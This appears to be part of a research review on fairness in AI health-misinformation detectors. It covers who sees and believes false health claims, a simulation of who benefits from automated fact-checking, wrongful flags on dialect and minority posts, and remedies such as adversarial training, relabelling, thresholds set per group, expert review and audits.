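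Lack of access to care is part of the reason people look for health information on social media. Among adults who do so, 29% of Hispanic adults and 23% of Black adults told KFF that not having a regular provider, or not being able to afford one, was a major reason, compared with 12% of white adults. The share was 25% among those earning less than $40,000 and 6% among those earning $90,000 or more. These figures don't measure what people find on social media, which may be an accurate post or a helpful patient group.

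Measuring exposure to false claims is harder, because most surveys ask people to judge what was false. Singh and Langford (2026), in *Perceptions of health misinformation on social media*, analysed a 2024 US government survey that asked people how much of the health information they saw on social media seemed false or misleading.

| Group | Answered "a lot" or "some" |
|---|---|
| White | 86.0% |
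| Black | 75.5% |
| Hispanic | 71.1% |
| Household income under $20,000 | 71.6% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 87.3% |

The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics. The odds that a Black respondent gave one of these answers were 0.54 times those of a comparable white respondent. If 86% of white respondents answered this way, about 77% of comparable Black respondents would.

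Black, Hispanic and poorer Americans may report less misinformation because they see less of it, recognise less of what they see, or are slower to call a post false. The question can't separate these explanations. It also misses the people who matter most here, those who believe the false claims they see and so don't report them as misinformation.

By contrast, Çeleğen and Sarıöz (2026) reviewed eight survey studies in *Exposure to health misinformation on social media across key health domains*. People from ethnic minorities repeatedly reported more exposure, as did younger people and those with lower health or digital literacy. But the share of people reporting exposure ranged from 10% to 87% between studies, and almost none of that variation was due to chance. Three of the studies used the same 2022 US survey, so the review counts some people more than once. One of those three put exposure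 at 10% and the other two put it at about 35%, which suggests that how a study defines exposure affects the result as much as who answers.

Tracking what people view avoids the problem of self-report. *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited* (Lyons, King and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 1,059 US adults with records of their web browsing and YouTube viewing. According to the University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults*, only 13% visited a low-credibility health site in four weeks, and such visits made up 3% of all health browsing. A tenth of the participants made more than three-quarters of these visits. Exposure rose with age, by more than older people's heavier health browsing could explain. It was highest among those who also read right-leaning partisan news.

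This is the strongest measurement of exposure, and it is a reason not to assume that the groups with the least access to care see the most misinformation. However, it covers websites and YouTube videos, while the detectors in question mostly judge posts in social media feeds. The study also found that people who already believed false health claims were more likely to come across dubious content, so some of the link between exposure and belief may exist because believers seek such content out.

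### Who believes them?

The same survey (KFF, 2026) asked about four false claims, including that measles vaccines have been proven to cause autism and that more people have died from Covid-19 vaccines than from the virus. Only 1% of adults called all four claims true, and at least three of them "definitely true", while 55% rejected all four with varying confidence. Another 31% fell into what KFF calls the "mixed middle", meaning they called some claims true and others false and were unsure about at least half of them.

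About 40% of Hispanic adults and 35% of Black adults were in this group, compared with 28% of white adults. The 7-point gap between Black and white adults barely exceeds its margin of error of just under 7 points. The gap between Republicans (44%) and Democrats (18%) was far wider. These figures describe uncertainty, which is common in every group. KFF's *Large Shares of Black Adults, Hispanic Adults, and Rural Residents are Unsure* (2023) found that many people in the three groups it names, and in the general public, called false health claims "probably true" or "probably false".

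Belief in vaccine myths differed more by access to a trusted health care provider than by race. Among the 16% of adults without a provider they trusted to answer questions, 46% thought it definitely or probably true that Covid-19 vaccines had killed more people than the virus, compared with 24% of everyone else. KFF found that the link held after it controlled for age, race and ethnicity, education, party and insurance. Among people who used social media for health information at least weekly, 37% believed the autism claim, compared with 16% of those who never used it for that purpose.

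Both links are correlations. A trusted doctor may talk patients out of false beliefs, but believing that vaccines kill may also lead people to stop trusting their doctors. KFF notes that people may lack a trusted provider because they distrust doctors in general or because they have poor access to care. Access plays some part, since 36% of those without a trusted provider were uninsured, compared with 7% of those with one.

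Jaiswal, LoSchiavo and Perlman (2020), in *Disinformation, misinformation and inequality-driven mistrust in the time of COVID-19*, argue that distrust of medicine often has a cause outside the person who feels it. By "inequality-driven mistrust" they mean distrust that grows out of structural racism and other forms of oppression. They also argue that people reach similar false beliefs in different ways. One person might doubt a vaccine because of a viral video, and another because doctors have ignored her pain for years. If they post the same false sentence, a detector should flag both posts. But the label may do little for the second person, because accepting it means trusting the kind of institution that let her down.

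Some false claims draw directly on this history. *A scoping review of COVID-19 online mis/disinformation in Black communities* describes claims that Black people were immune to the virus and that it was created to control population growth. Rumours about the virus's origins were especially prominent in studies from African countries, where past exploitation had caused resentment of Western elites.

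Mistrust can also grow without an obvious falsehood for a detector to catch. *Impacts of Sexual and Reproductive Health and Rights Misinformation in Digital Spaces*, a 2025 review, describes a study finding that many Black, Latinx and multiracial people began to question the safety of PrEP, medication that prevents HIV infection, after seeing targeted adverts from lawyers. An advert reading "Did this HIV drug damage your kidneys? You may be owed money" (an invented example) makes no claim that a fact-checker could easily rate false. In *PrEP-related medical, structural and institutional mistrust among a socioeconomically diverse sample*, Jaiswal, Griffin and colleagues (2026) studied young gay, bisexual and other sexual minority men and connected such mistrust to the men's experiences of inequity. The researchers conclude that institutions must undo harm and earn trust, which a detector cannot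 do.

Marginalised communities also counter misinformation themselves. *Disparities by design* (Schirmer, Walter and Horvát, 2025) points out that Latinx and Asian community organisations have set up their own fact-checking websites and volunteer teams. The essay also states that marginalised communities are disproportionately exposed to false narratives. The surveys and browsing data more clearly support a narrower claim, that people without a doctor they trust are more likely to believe false claims about vaccines.

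### Does belief change what people do?

False beliefs and vaccination decisions are closely linked. Among parents who had skipped or delayed a recommended childhood vaccine, 57% told KFF that the claim linking vaccines to autism was definitely or probably true, compared with 30% of parents who had kept up to date. For the claim that measles vaccines are more dangerous than measles, the shares were 43% and 18%. The relationship held after KFF controlled for age, education and party. But a parent who missed an appointment for another reason might later adopt a belief that justifies missing it, and distrust of doctors could cause both the belief and the decision.

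KFF describes a 2026 trial, published in *JAMA Network Open*, that tested ways to encourage more than 1,200 parents to vaccinate their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Some parents talked to an AI chatbot that addressed their main reason for not vaccinating, and others read existing public health materials. Both made parents more willing to vaccinate straight afterwards, and the effect of the written materials was still there 45 days later. Neither meaningfully raised the number of children vaccinated. The researchers suspect that practical obstacles, such as booking an appointment, stopped willing parents from getting their children vaccinated.

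The trial weakens the assumption that changing people's beliefs changes their health, but it tested accurate information. False information could have a stronger effect, because skipping an appointment takes no effort. A better detector might correct a belief among families who struggle to see a doctor and still leave their children unvaccinated.

### A simulation of who benefits

Nobody outside the platforms can easily observe the whole chain, so Neumann and Wolczynski simulated part of it with a model of Twitter in which users read, believe and pass on claims. They then compared how much different communities gained from AI-assisted fact-checking.

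The team began with a follower network of about 450,000 Twitter users that other researchers had collected to study a scientific rumour. An algorithm sorted the accounts into communities by who followed whom, and the team used three of them: a majority with about 75% of the accounts, a smaller minority, and a small group treated as experts. Each of ten repetitions used a random 15% of the accounts in these communities, or roughly 13,500. "Minority" refers only to the community's size. The team thinks the communities probably reflect different parts of the world.

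The simulated users discuss two topics, one that matters more to the majority and one that matters more to the minority. Both communities start out equally ill-informed about both. The experts know both topics well and care about them equally. In health, the topics might be rumours about flu shots and rumours about a treatment for sickle cell disease.

Each user has a belief score for each topic, where a higher score means a poorer grasp of the facts. When a user reads their *n*th post on a topic, the score changes as follows:

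new belief = old belief + *α* × *V* × (1 + *I*) / (*n* + 1)

Here *V* is 1 for a false claim, −1 for an accurate claim that counters misinformation, and 0 for an irrelevant post. *I* is how much the topic matters to the user, usually between 0 and 1, and *α* sets the speed of learning. The first post on a topic shifts belief 5.5 times as much as the tenth. Belief shifts 1.5 times as much in a user whose *I* is 0.8 as in one whose *I* is 0.2. This builds in the assumption that people are most easily swayed on the subjects they care about.

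Users with higher belief scores also post and share more false claims. Some accounts are bots, which post more false claims than any ordinary user. Neumann and Wolczynski adjusted the settings until false claims spread further than true ones, in patterns like those an earlier study found in about 128,000 rumour cascades on the real Twitter.

Halfway through each run, the team trained a check-worthiness model on the claims that had circulated so far. The model multiplied two predictions, how check-worthy people would consider a claim and how many would read it, and the claims with the highest scores went to fact-checkers. Any claim they found false vanished from the network. The team varied three choices:

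- **Training claims:** the most widely spread claims overall, or an equal number of the most widely spread claims from each community.
- **Annotators:** users picked at random, equal numbers from each community, or members of the community that knew the topic best.
- **Claims to check:** the highest-scoring claims overall, or the highest-scoring claims on each topic.

The table compares every combination with a run that had no fact-checking. It shows how much lower the average belief score was with fact-checking, with more weight on the topics each user cared about. Larger numbers mean a larger benefit.

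| Choice | Option | Whole network | Majority | Minority | Majority benefit ÷ minority benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training claims | Most spread overall | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 1.33 |
| | Equal number per community | 0.034 | 0.041 | 0.022 | 1.86 |
| Annotators | Random | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 1.70 |
| | Equal number per community | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 1.82 |
| | Most knowledgeable community | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 1.50 |
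| Claims to check | Highest overall | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.018 | 1.94 |
| | Highest per topic | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 1.32 |

The majority gained more under every option. Drawing training claims equally from each community helped both groups, but it helped the majority far more, so the gap widened. This is probably because the model still prioritised claims with many expected readers. Better training helped it find more popular falsehoods, and most of the accounts belonged to the majority.

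Checking the top claims on each topic was the only one of these changes that helped the minority but hurt the majority. It raised the minority's benefit from 0.018 to 0.022, lowered the majority's from 0.035 to 0.029, and slightly reduced the benefit to the network as a whole. Someone who wants to narrow the gap between the groups would prefer this change. For someone who cares only about how well the minority does, equal sampling of training claims worked just as well, bringing the minority to the same 0.022 without hurting anyone. The minority benefited most when knowledgeable users supplied the labels.

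The result for knowledgeable annotators is puzzling because, under the paper's formula, better-informed annotators are less likely to mark a false claim as check-worthy, which should have made their labels nearly useless. The formula may be misprinted, but the result needs checking against the code.

Neumann and Wolczynski say that their numbers can help to rank the options but don't estimate effects on a real platform. A fall of 0.02 in a belief score has no known equivalent in vaccinations or hospital visits. The team chose the sizes of the communities, what they cared about and how much they knew, and different choices could produce a different gap. The small standard errors, 0.001 or 0.002, measure only random variation between runs, not whether these assumptions are right. Matching the spread of real rumours is a useful check on how users share claims, but it doesn't test the belief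 formula, since people could share in the same pattern while changing their minds differently.

The simulation also simplifies fact-checking. Its fact-checkers make no mistakes, so no claim is wrongly flagged. Every false claim they check disappears at once, and the system always knows a claim's topic. The model uses only how claims spread and who spreads them, so the simulated claims have no text. This leaves out any effect of dialect or language. The simulation still shows that a gap in benefits can arise even if a detector handles every group's language equally well.

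### When the flagged post is accurate

A wrongful flag first harms the person who wrote the post. Neumann and colleagues cite research showing that warning labels make posts less credible, so a label on an accurate post takes away credibility it deserved. People whose posts are repeatedly labeled may also lose standing with friends. The harm is worse when people are writing about themselves. Hate speech detectors, for example, have wrongly flagged statements such as "I am gay". Similarly, a health misinformation detector might flag a transgender man's accurate account of his own cervical screening because its training data contained few such accounts.

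Wrongly removing a post about someone's own health experience also harms readers who want to learn from it. Among US adults who use social media for health information, 36% told KFF that a major reason was to learn from people with the same condition or similar experiences. Three in ten LGBT adults who use social media this way said that cost or not having a regular provider was a major reason, so these adults may have few other places to ask.

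How often this happens to Black, transgender or disabled users is unknown, and research on hate speech can't fill the gap, because it concerns posts that platforms would remove under different rules. The distinction matters because platforms remove accurate health posts for many reasons, as these invented examples show:

| Accurate post | What happens | Rule applied | Error by a misinformation detector? |
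|---|---|---|---|
| A Black patient describes the Tuskegee syphilis study | Warning label | Misinformation | Yes |
| A clinic shows how to check a breast for lumps | Removal | Nudity | No |
| A nurse explains how to take abortion pills | Removal | Drug sales | No |
| A disabled user jokes about their condition using a reclaimed slur | Removal | Hate speech | No |

A platform suppressed health information from all four authors, but a fairer misinformation detector would have helped only the first. A study that counted all four together would greatly overstate how much of the harm the detector caused. Sexual and reproductive health information is especially prone to this confusion, because it often involves nudity, medicines or both.

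Surveys of users are also poor evidence of a detector's false positive rate, though they are good evidence of how users experience moderation. People can report that a post disappeared, but they may not know which rule the platform applied or whether software or a person made the decision. Some will be wrong about whether their post was accurate. If a platform quietly shows a post to fewer people, the user who wrote it may never find out, while another user may blame a detector when a post just wasn't popular.

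To measure wrongful flags, an auditor would have to save a sample of posts soon after they appeared, because outsiders usually can't recover a post once a platform has removed it. Medical experts would then judge which posts were accurate. The auditor would record which of the accurate posts the platform labelled or removed, and under which rule, and compare the rates for different groups of authors.

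## Which remedies reduce the gap, and what do they cost?

Developers can change how they train a detector, and platforms can change its threshold for flagging posts or what happens after it flags one. Most tests of the training methods come from hate-speech and toxicity detection, where much of the gap arises because annotators misread African American English (AAE). The same methods might help with health misinformation, but the size of any improvement would probably differ.

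### Hiding dialect during training

Adversarial training aims to stop a classifier from using dialect as a clue. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, combined three neural networks. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier uses those numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive, and an "adversary" uses the same numbers to predict whether it is in AAE. Training has four steps:

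1. The encoder and classifier learn to predict abuse in the usual way. The encoder's numbers still carry plenty of information about dialect.
2. The adversary learns to predict dialect from those numbers, while the encoder stays fixed.
3. The adversary stays fixed while the encoder and classifier train again. They now have to predict abuse well and also push the adversary's prediction towards 50%, which is a pure guess.
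4. Steps 2 and 3 alternate for ten rounds.

In step 3, the training minimises

*α* × (error in predicting abuse) + (1 − *α*) × (distance of the adversary's prediction from 50%)

The team set *α* at 0.05, which puts most of the weight on hiding dialect. The finished classifier doesn't need the adversary, so it can classify new posts that have no dialect labels.

Xia and colleagues used the same two tweet collections as Sap and colleagues:

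| Training collection | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tweets | Harmless AAE tweets labelled abusive | 20.94% | 17.69% |
| 100,000 tweets | Overall accuracy | 81.18% | 80.27% |
| 100,000 tweets | Overall F1 | 66.15 | 66.80 |
| 25,000 tweets | Harmless AAE tweets labelled offensive | 38.27% | 42.59% |
| 25,000 tweets | Overall accuracy | 91.90% | 90.68% |
| 25,000 tweets | Overall F1 | 75.15 | 76.05 |

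On the larger collection, the method removed about one in six wrongful "abusive" labels on AAE tweets and lowered accuracy by about a point. The team reports false positive rates only for AAE, so the results don't show how much the gap between dialects narrowed.

On the smaller collection, the false positive rate rose. Annotators had labelled 97% of its AAE test tweets as toxic, leaving only 49 harmless ones, so the rise amounts to about two tweets. But the rate also rose slightly, from 23.68% to 24.34%, on about 20,000 other AAE tweets that the team assumed were harmless. This is probably because the training data contained almost no harmless AAE. A health dataset whose AAE posts were nearly all rumours would cause the same problem.

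The method also removed only part of the dialect information. When training continued for too long, accuracy at detecting hate speech fell sharply.

### Correcting the labels

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared automated methods with the more direct remedy of changing labels that were probably wrong. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the larger collection, excluding its spam.

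One automated method trains the main model alongside a second model whose only input is dialect scores. The second model accounts for whatever dialect alone can predict, which pushes the main model to learn other patterns. Developers discard the second model after training. Another method trains only on the one-third of tweets whose labels a model had predicted with the least confidence.

To correct labels, the team had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If annotators had called a tweet toxic but a classifier rated the rewrite non-toxic, the team changed the tweet's label to "non-toxic". This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets that annotators had called toxic.

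| Method | False positive rate on AAE | F1 | Black users' flag rate minus white users' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 16.84% | 92.33 | 5.37 points |
| Training alongside a dialect-only model | 16.07% | 92.26 | 5.06 points |
| Keeping a random third of the tweets | 16.67% | 92.18 | 4.96 points |
| Keeping the hardest third | 13.71% | 92.61 | 5.31 points |
| Relabelling | 12.69% | 91.64 | 3.67 points |

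The last column comes from separate tweets by people who had reported their race. Keeping the hardest third helped with AAE but barely changed the difference between Black and white users. Relabelling did best on both measures, probably because the other methods still trained the model to treat the annotators' mistakes as correct. The small fall in F1 may not mean the model got worse, since the test labels contain the same mistakes.

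However, the team changed labels in only one direction and only for AAE, which would reduce flags on AAE even where a new label was wrong. Three of the researchers checked 50 changes and agreed with 84%, which suggests that about 150 of the 954 were mistakes. The false positive rate and F1 can't show whether the model then missed more abuse in AAE. Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3 this way in practice because its training data probably included few varieties of AAE. They recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts to label tweets.

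Relabelling should work better for health misinformation than for toxicity. If "My son be running a fever after his shots" and its Standard American English (SAE) version have different labels, at least one label is wrong, and a doctor can say which. The main drawback is the time this takes the doctor.

Balancing the training data, which Lwowski and Rios tried with flu tweets, can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) trained toxicity classifiers on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, with and without identity words such as "gay". Among comments that mentioned an identity, the share that were toxic but missed by their simplest model fell from 8% to 5%, but the share wrongly flagged as toxic rose from 3% to 10%. They report these figures as error rates, but their other results make sense only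 if the figures are shares of all comments that mentioned an identity.

### What newer training methods add

Fine-tuning on text from minority communities has had a small effect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* compared GPT-4o-mini with Latimer, a version fine-tuned on material such as oral histories and grassroots publications. Latimer's false positive rate for anger was 2.6 times as high in dialect-heavy tweets as in other tweets, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4o-mini. Latimer's overall F1 was slightly lower, at 0.56 compared with 0.59.

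*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* describes a way to change a model's behaviour without retraining it. The researchers ran 7,000 pairs of tweets in African American English (AAE) and their Standard American English (SAE) translations through each model, and averaged the difference in internal activity between the two versions. They then added a multiple of that average at four layers as the model ran. Across six models, this "steering" made continuations of AAE text match its dialect about twice as much as the best alternative did, and largely preserved fluency in SAE. But a model that continues a post in AAE may still mislabel it as true or false. Steering also requires access to a model's internals, which a platform renting a closed model wouldn't have.

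Researchers have tested a few methods on misinformation itself. Lucas and colleagues trained detectors on dialect versions, which raised some detectors' F1 scores but often increased false positives. Wan and colleagues found that when the link between writing style and truth changed, even detectors designed to resist shortcuts gave scores that poorly matched the probability that an item was false. Detectors based on large language models were more stable.

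In *Two Birds with One Stone*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) improved rumour detectors without using group labels in training. Their method repeatedly searches for a split of the training items into two sets on which the model does badly, then trains the model to do well on both. On one dataset, BERT's accuracy rose from 72.6% to 75.7%, and the largest difference between topics in the share of items labelled as rumours fell from 41.9 to 29.5 percentage points. Equal shares are a doubtful goal if some topics attract more rumours than others. The study also compared topics, platforms, and certified and uncertified authors, not races or dialects.

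The study also found that reducing one gap can widen others. A detector designed to ignore topic had a smaller gap between topics than BERT did, but wider gaps between platforms and between certified and uncertified authors. A developer who reduces a dialect gap should therefore check for gaps between other groups too.

### A separate threshold for each group

Changing the threshold is cheaper than retraining. In the earlier invented example, group B wrote 9,000 accurate posts and 1,000 false ones. Suppose the platform raises the threshold for B's posts only:

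| Group B's posts | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate posts flagged | 900 (10%) | 450 (5%) |
| False posts missed | 300 (30%) | 420 (42%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 43.8% | 56.3% |

B's false positive rate now equals A's, but the gap in false negative rates has grown from 15 points to 27. An auditor who checked only false positives would conclude that the problem was solved, even though the detector has become less fair as measured by the larger of the two gaps.

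The platform avoids 450 wrongful flags but misses 120 more false posts, so it avoids 3.75 wrongful flags for each extra miss. The change is worthwhile only if a missed false post does less than 3.75 times as much harm as a wrongful flag. That may be true of a mild rumour about sore arms, but it probably isn't true of a fake cure that persuades people to stop taking insulin.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites a proof that when false positive rates must be equal, the rule with the best overall result uses a different threshold for each group. A single threshold can also treat groups very differently. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that one popular toxicity model scored African American English text 1.8 times as toxic as Standard American English text on average.

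Setting thresholds by language is a less sensitive matter than setting them by race, because platforms can usually identify a post's language without guessing about its author. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested a toxicity classifier whose typical score for harmless text was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 41.9% of harmless cases in French and 57.8% in Portuguese, and missed 54.3% of hateful cases in French and 24.6% in Portuguese. Separate thresholds could even out these errors, but the classifier would still be poor at telling hateful cases from harmless ones. A hateful case scored higher than a harmless one only 53% of the time in French and 62% in Portuguese, compared with 50% for random guessing.

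In the example, the higher threshold means fewer wrongful labels for group B's authors but more missed false claims for its readers, so members of the same community may disagree about it. Doctors can estimate how dangerous a false claim is, but they have no special authority to decide how much wrongful labelling a community should accept in return for protection. The platform should publish the counts of both errors and give people from the affected community real influence over the threshold.

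Giving minority groups a few seats on a general panel may not be enough. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, used 16,221 Americans' judgements of online comments to simulate moderation by different groups of people. Even when the moderators matched the US population, moderation removed a smaller share of the toxicity perceived by Black users than of that perceived by any other racial group. When five moderators voted on each comment, Black users remained less protected than white users until about 60% of the pool was Black. A majority could similarly outvote a small community on how to weigh missed misinformation against wrongly flagged accurate posts, even though health claims, unlike toxicity, have a factual answer.

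**Inferred race is a poor basis for setting thresholds.** In the United States, constitutional limits on racial classification apply to government bodies, so a public health agency that set thresholds by race would face a harder legal challenge than a private platform would. Some civil rights laws also cover companies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

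Inferring race from dialect would also create practical problems. A Black user who wrote in SAE would get the stricter threshold, and a white seller of fake cures could imitate AAE to get the looser one. Someone who switched between dialects would face different thresholds from one post to the next.

A platform can avoid these problems by setting thresholds according to how dangerous the claim is, regardless of who posts it. It could require a high score before flagging a post about a common side effect, and a much lower one for a post about drinking bleach. This would narrow the gap only if the wrongful flags on B's posts were mostly on low-risk subjects, which an audit could check.

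### Checking claims against evidence

A detector that compares a claim with medical evidence needs to rely less on the post's style, but this approach has had mixed results on health claims. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) compared systems on several datasets, using an F1 score averaged over the possible verdicts. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the best system that retrieved evidence scored 0.615, compared with 0.515 for the best untrained model without retrieval. On PUBHEALTH, whose claims journalists had checked, retrieval scored 0.356, compared with 0.431 without it and 0.513 for a small trained classifier.

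The paper concludes that retrieval can help a model with claims that match the biomedical sources but can distract it from broader public health misinformation. However, the system with retrieval used a model a third as large as the one without, which makes its lead on SciFact more impressive and its poor result on PUBHEALTH harder to attribute to retrieval.

Evidence also has to cover a community's own rumours. *An Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Transformer Framework for Health Misinformation Verification* (2026) tried retrieval on Nigerian health claims, using evidence based on World Health Organization material. Global fact sheets may not cover a local rumour, such as one about tiger nut drinks, and a system that finds no evidence may judge the claim by its writing style instead.

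Retrieval can introduce its own bias. Tang and colleagues found that search systems rank the right answer lower when a question is in AAE. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) measured unfairness across race, age and seven other categories, with 0 as the best score. For a small Llama model, the overall score rose from 0.023 without retrieval to 0.167 with one search system and 0.431 with another, while for Mistral 7B it stayed between 0.32 and 0.36. An operator therefore has to test its model and search system together.

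*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing documents for balance between groups as well as relevance. For health claims, this could leave out a more relevant document, which might be the one with the correct answer.

### Reviewers who know the language

People who know a dialect or language can catch a detector's mistakes. Suppose reviewers who know group B's dialect check all 1,600 of the group's originally flagged posts. If they clear 90% of the accurate posts and mistakenly clear 5% of the false ones, wrongful flags fall from 900 to 90 and missed falsehoods rise from 300 to 335. Both totals are far lower than with the higher threshold. At three minutes a post, the review would take 80 hours.

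*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recommends saving reviewers' time by sending them only uncertain cases in poorly served languages. But most of the dialect-related false positives in Lucas and colleagues' tests had very high scores, so reviewers who saw only posts with middling scores would miss them. Reviewers should also check a random sample of high-scoring posts, and a random sample of unflagged posts to find missed falsehoods.

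Some evidence suggests that knowing the language of a post changes moderation decisions. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, mostly about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Ten Arab annotators judged each post, and about 60% of annotators thought the posts broke none of Facebook's rules. But users supplied the posts and may have picked the deletions they found most unfair. The annotators may also have sympathised with the posts' politics, which would matter less when judging a health claim, such as one about measles.

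Human review can be slow. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that health notes on X took a median of 17.6 hours to receive a helpfulness status. A reviewer working through a queue might be faster, but a platform still has to decide whether to show the label while the post awaits review.

Appeals cost less because reviewers see only the posts that authors contest. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to offer an appeal and doesn't allow software alone to decide it. But appeals can widen a gap if one group uses them less. Suppose half of group A's wrongly flagged authors appeal, a fifth of group B's do, and all of them win. A's false positive rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, and B's from 10% to 8%, so B's rate goes from twice A's to more than three times A's. Appeals by authors also don't help readers who see a false post that the detector missed.

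### Community members as annotators

Community members can correct misreadings before a detector learns from them. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, annotators fluent in AAE agreed with each other about anger more than other annotators did (0.71 compared with 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though there were only three fluent annotators. For health posts, annotators also need medical knowledge. Someone fluent in AAE can explain that "That shot don't give nobody autism" denies that a vaccine causes autism, but may not know whether a less familiar claim is true.

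Health projects have mostly used medical experts to label data. For *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (2026), four medical professionals labelled 950 messages. They began with two rounds of 50 messages and one of 300, revising the guidelines when they disagreed, and reached an agreement score of 0.65. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues also used trained experts, who marked about 3,500 examples of bias and related problems in 10,594 pages of medical teaching material. Neither project shows whether community annotators would reduce a detector's errors on a minority group's posts.

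Developers could combine community and medical knowledge by having a community member write down what a post claims and a doctor judge that claim. This would cost more per label, so they might use it only for posts where annotators disagree.

### Reporting errors by group

Publishing error rates shows whether another remedy has worked, though it doesn't correct any posts itself. *Bridging the Infodemic Equity Gap* calls for health misinformation measures to be broken down by group. Reports need to cover both harmless posts that were flagged and harmful posts that were missed. In one test in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a keyword filter run on Hindi written in Latin letters flagged no harmless text but missed all the hateful text, because the filter's Hindi keywords were in a different script.

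Small samples can make a fair system look unfair. According to the same paper, if a detector had the same 10% error rate in ten languages and an auditor tested 100 posts in each, the highest and lowest measured error rates would differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. An auditor needs about 200 posts per language for an 80% chance of detecting a language whose error rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 for a 5-point difference.

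The test posts also have to be comparable across groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups. When the researchers compared the same sentences with only the group names changed, the excess error rate for statements about Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Differences in topic could distort a health audit in the same way.

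### Does measuring fairness threaten privacy?

To compare errors by race, disability or sexuality, someone has to know or guess who belongs to each group. The guesses can leak, or a company or government can use them for another purpose. The risk is more serious with health posts, because a file that links an account to an inferred sexuality and posts about HIV medication could expose someone even if the inference is wrong. People who never agreed to be classified this way may reasonably prefer a less accurate detector.

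Some remedies, such as Chen, Wu and colleagues' rumour detectors, need no group labels. In *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, Brown and Russell (2026) narrowed error gaps between demographic groups by adjusting scores according to numerical descriptions of faces. Such methods reduce the privacy risk but don't remove it, because a description of a face can reveal sensitive traits. Developers also still need group labels on some test data to check whether the gap has narrowed.

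The privacy objection is much stronger against group-specific thresholds than against audits. Group-specific thresholds require a guess about which group each post comes from, for as long as the system runs. Adversarial training needs dialect labels only for the training text, and an audit needs them only for a sample. In both cases, developers can label the dialect of the text without recording the author's race.

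Auditors can also ask people their race instead of guessing it. The tweets that Zhou and colleagues used to compare Black and white users came from 4,132 survey participants who had reported their own race, 374 of them African American. A platform could recruit a similar panel, get members' permission to check the flags on their health posts, and publish only the totals for each group. Volunteers may differ from other users, and the platform would need to make an extra effort to recruit people from small minorities.
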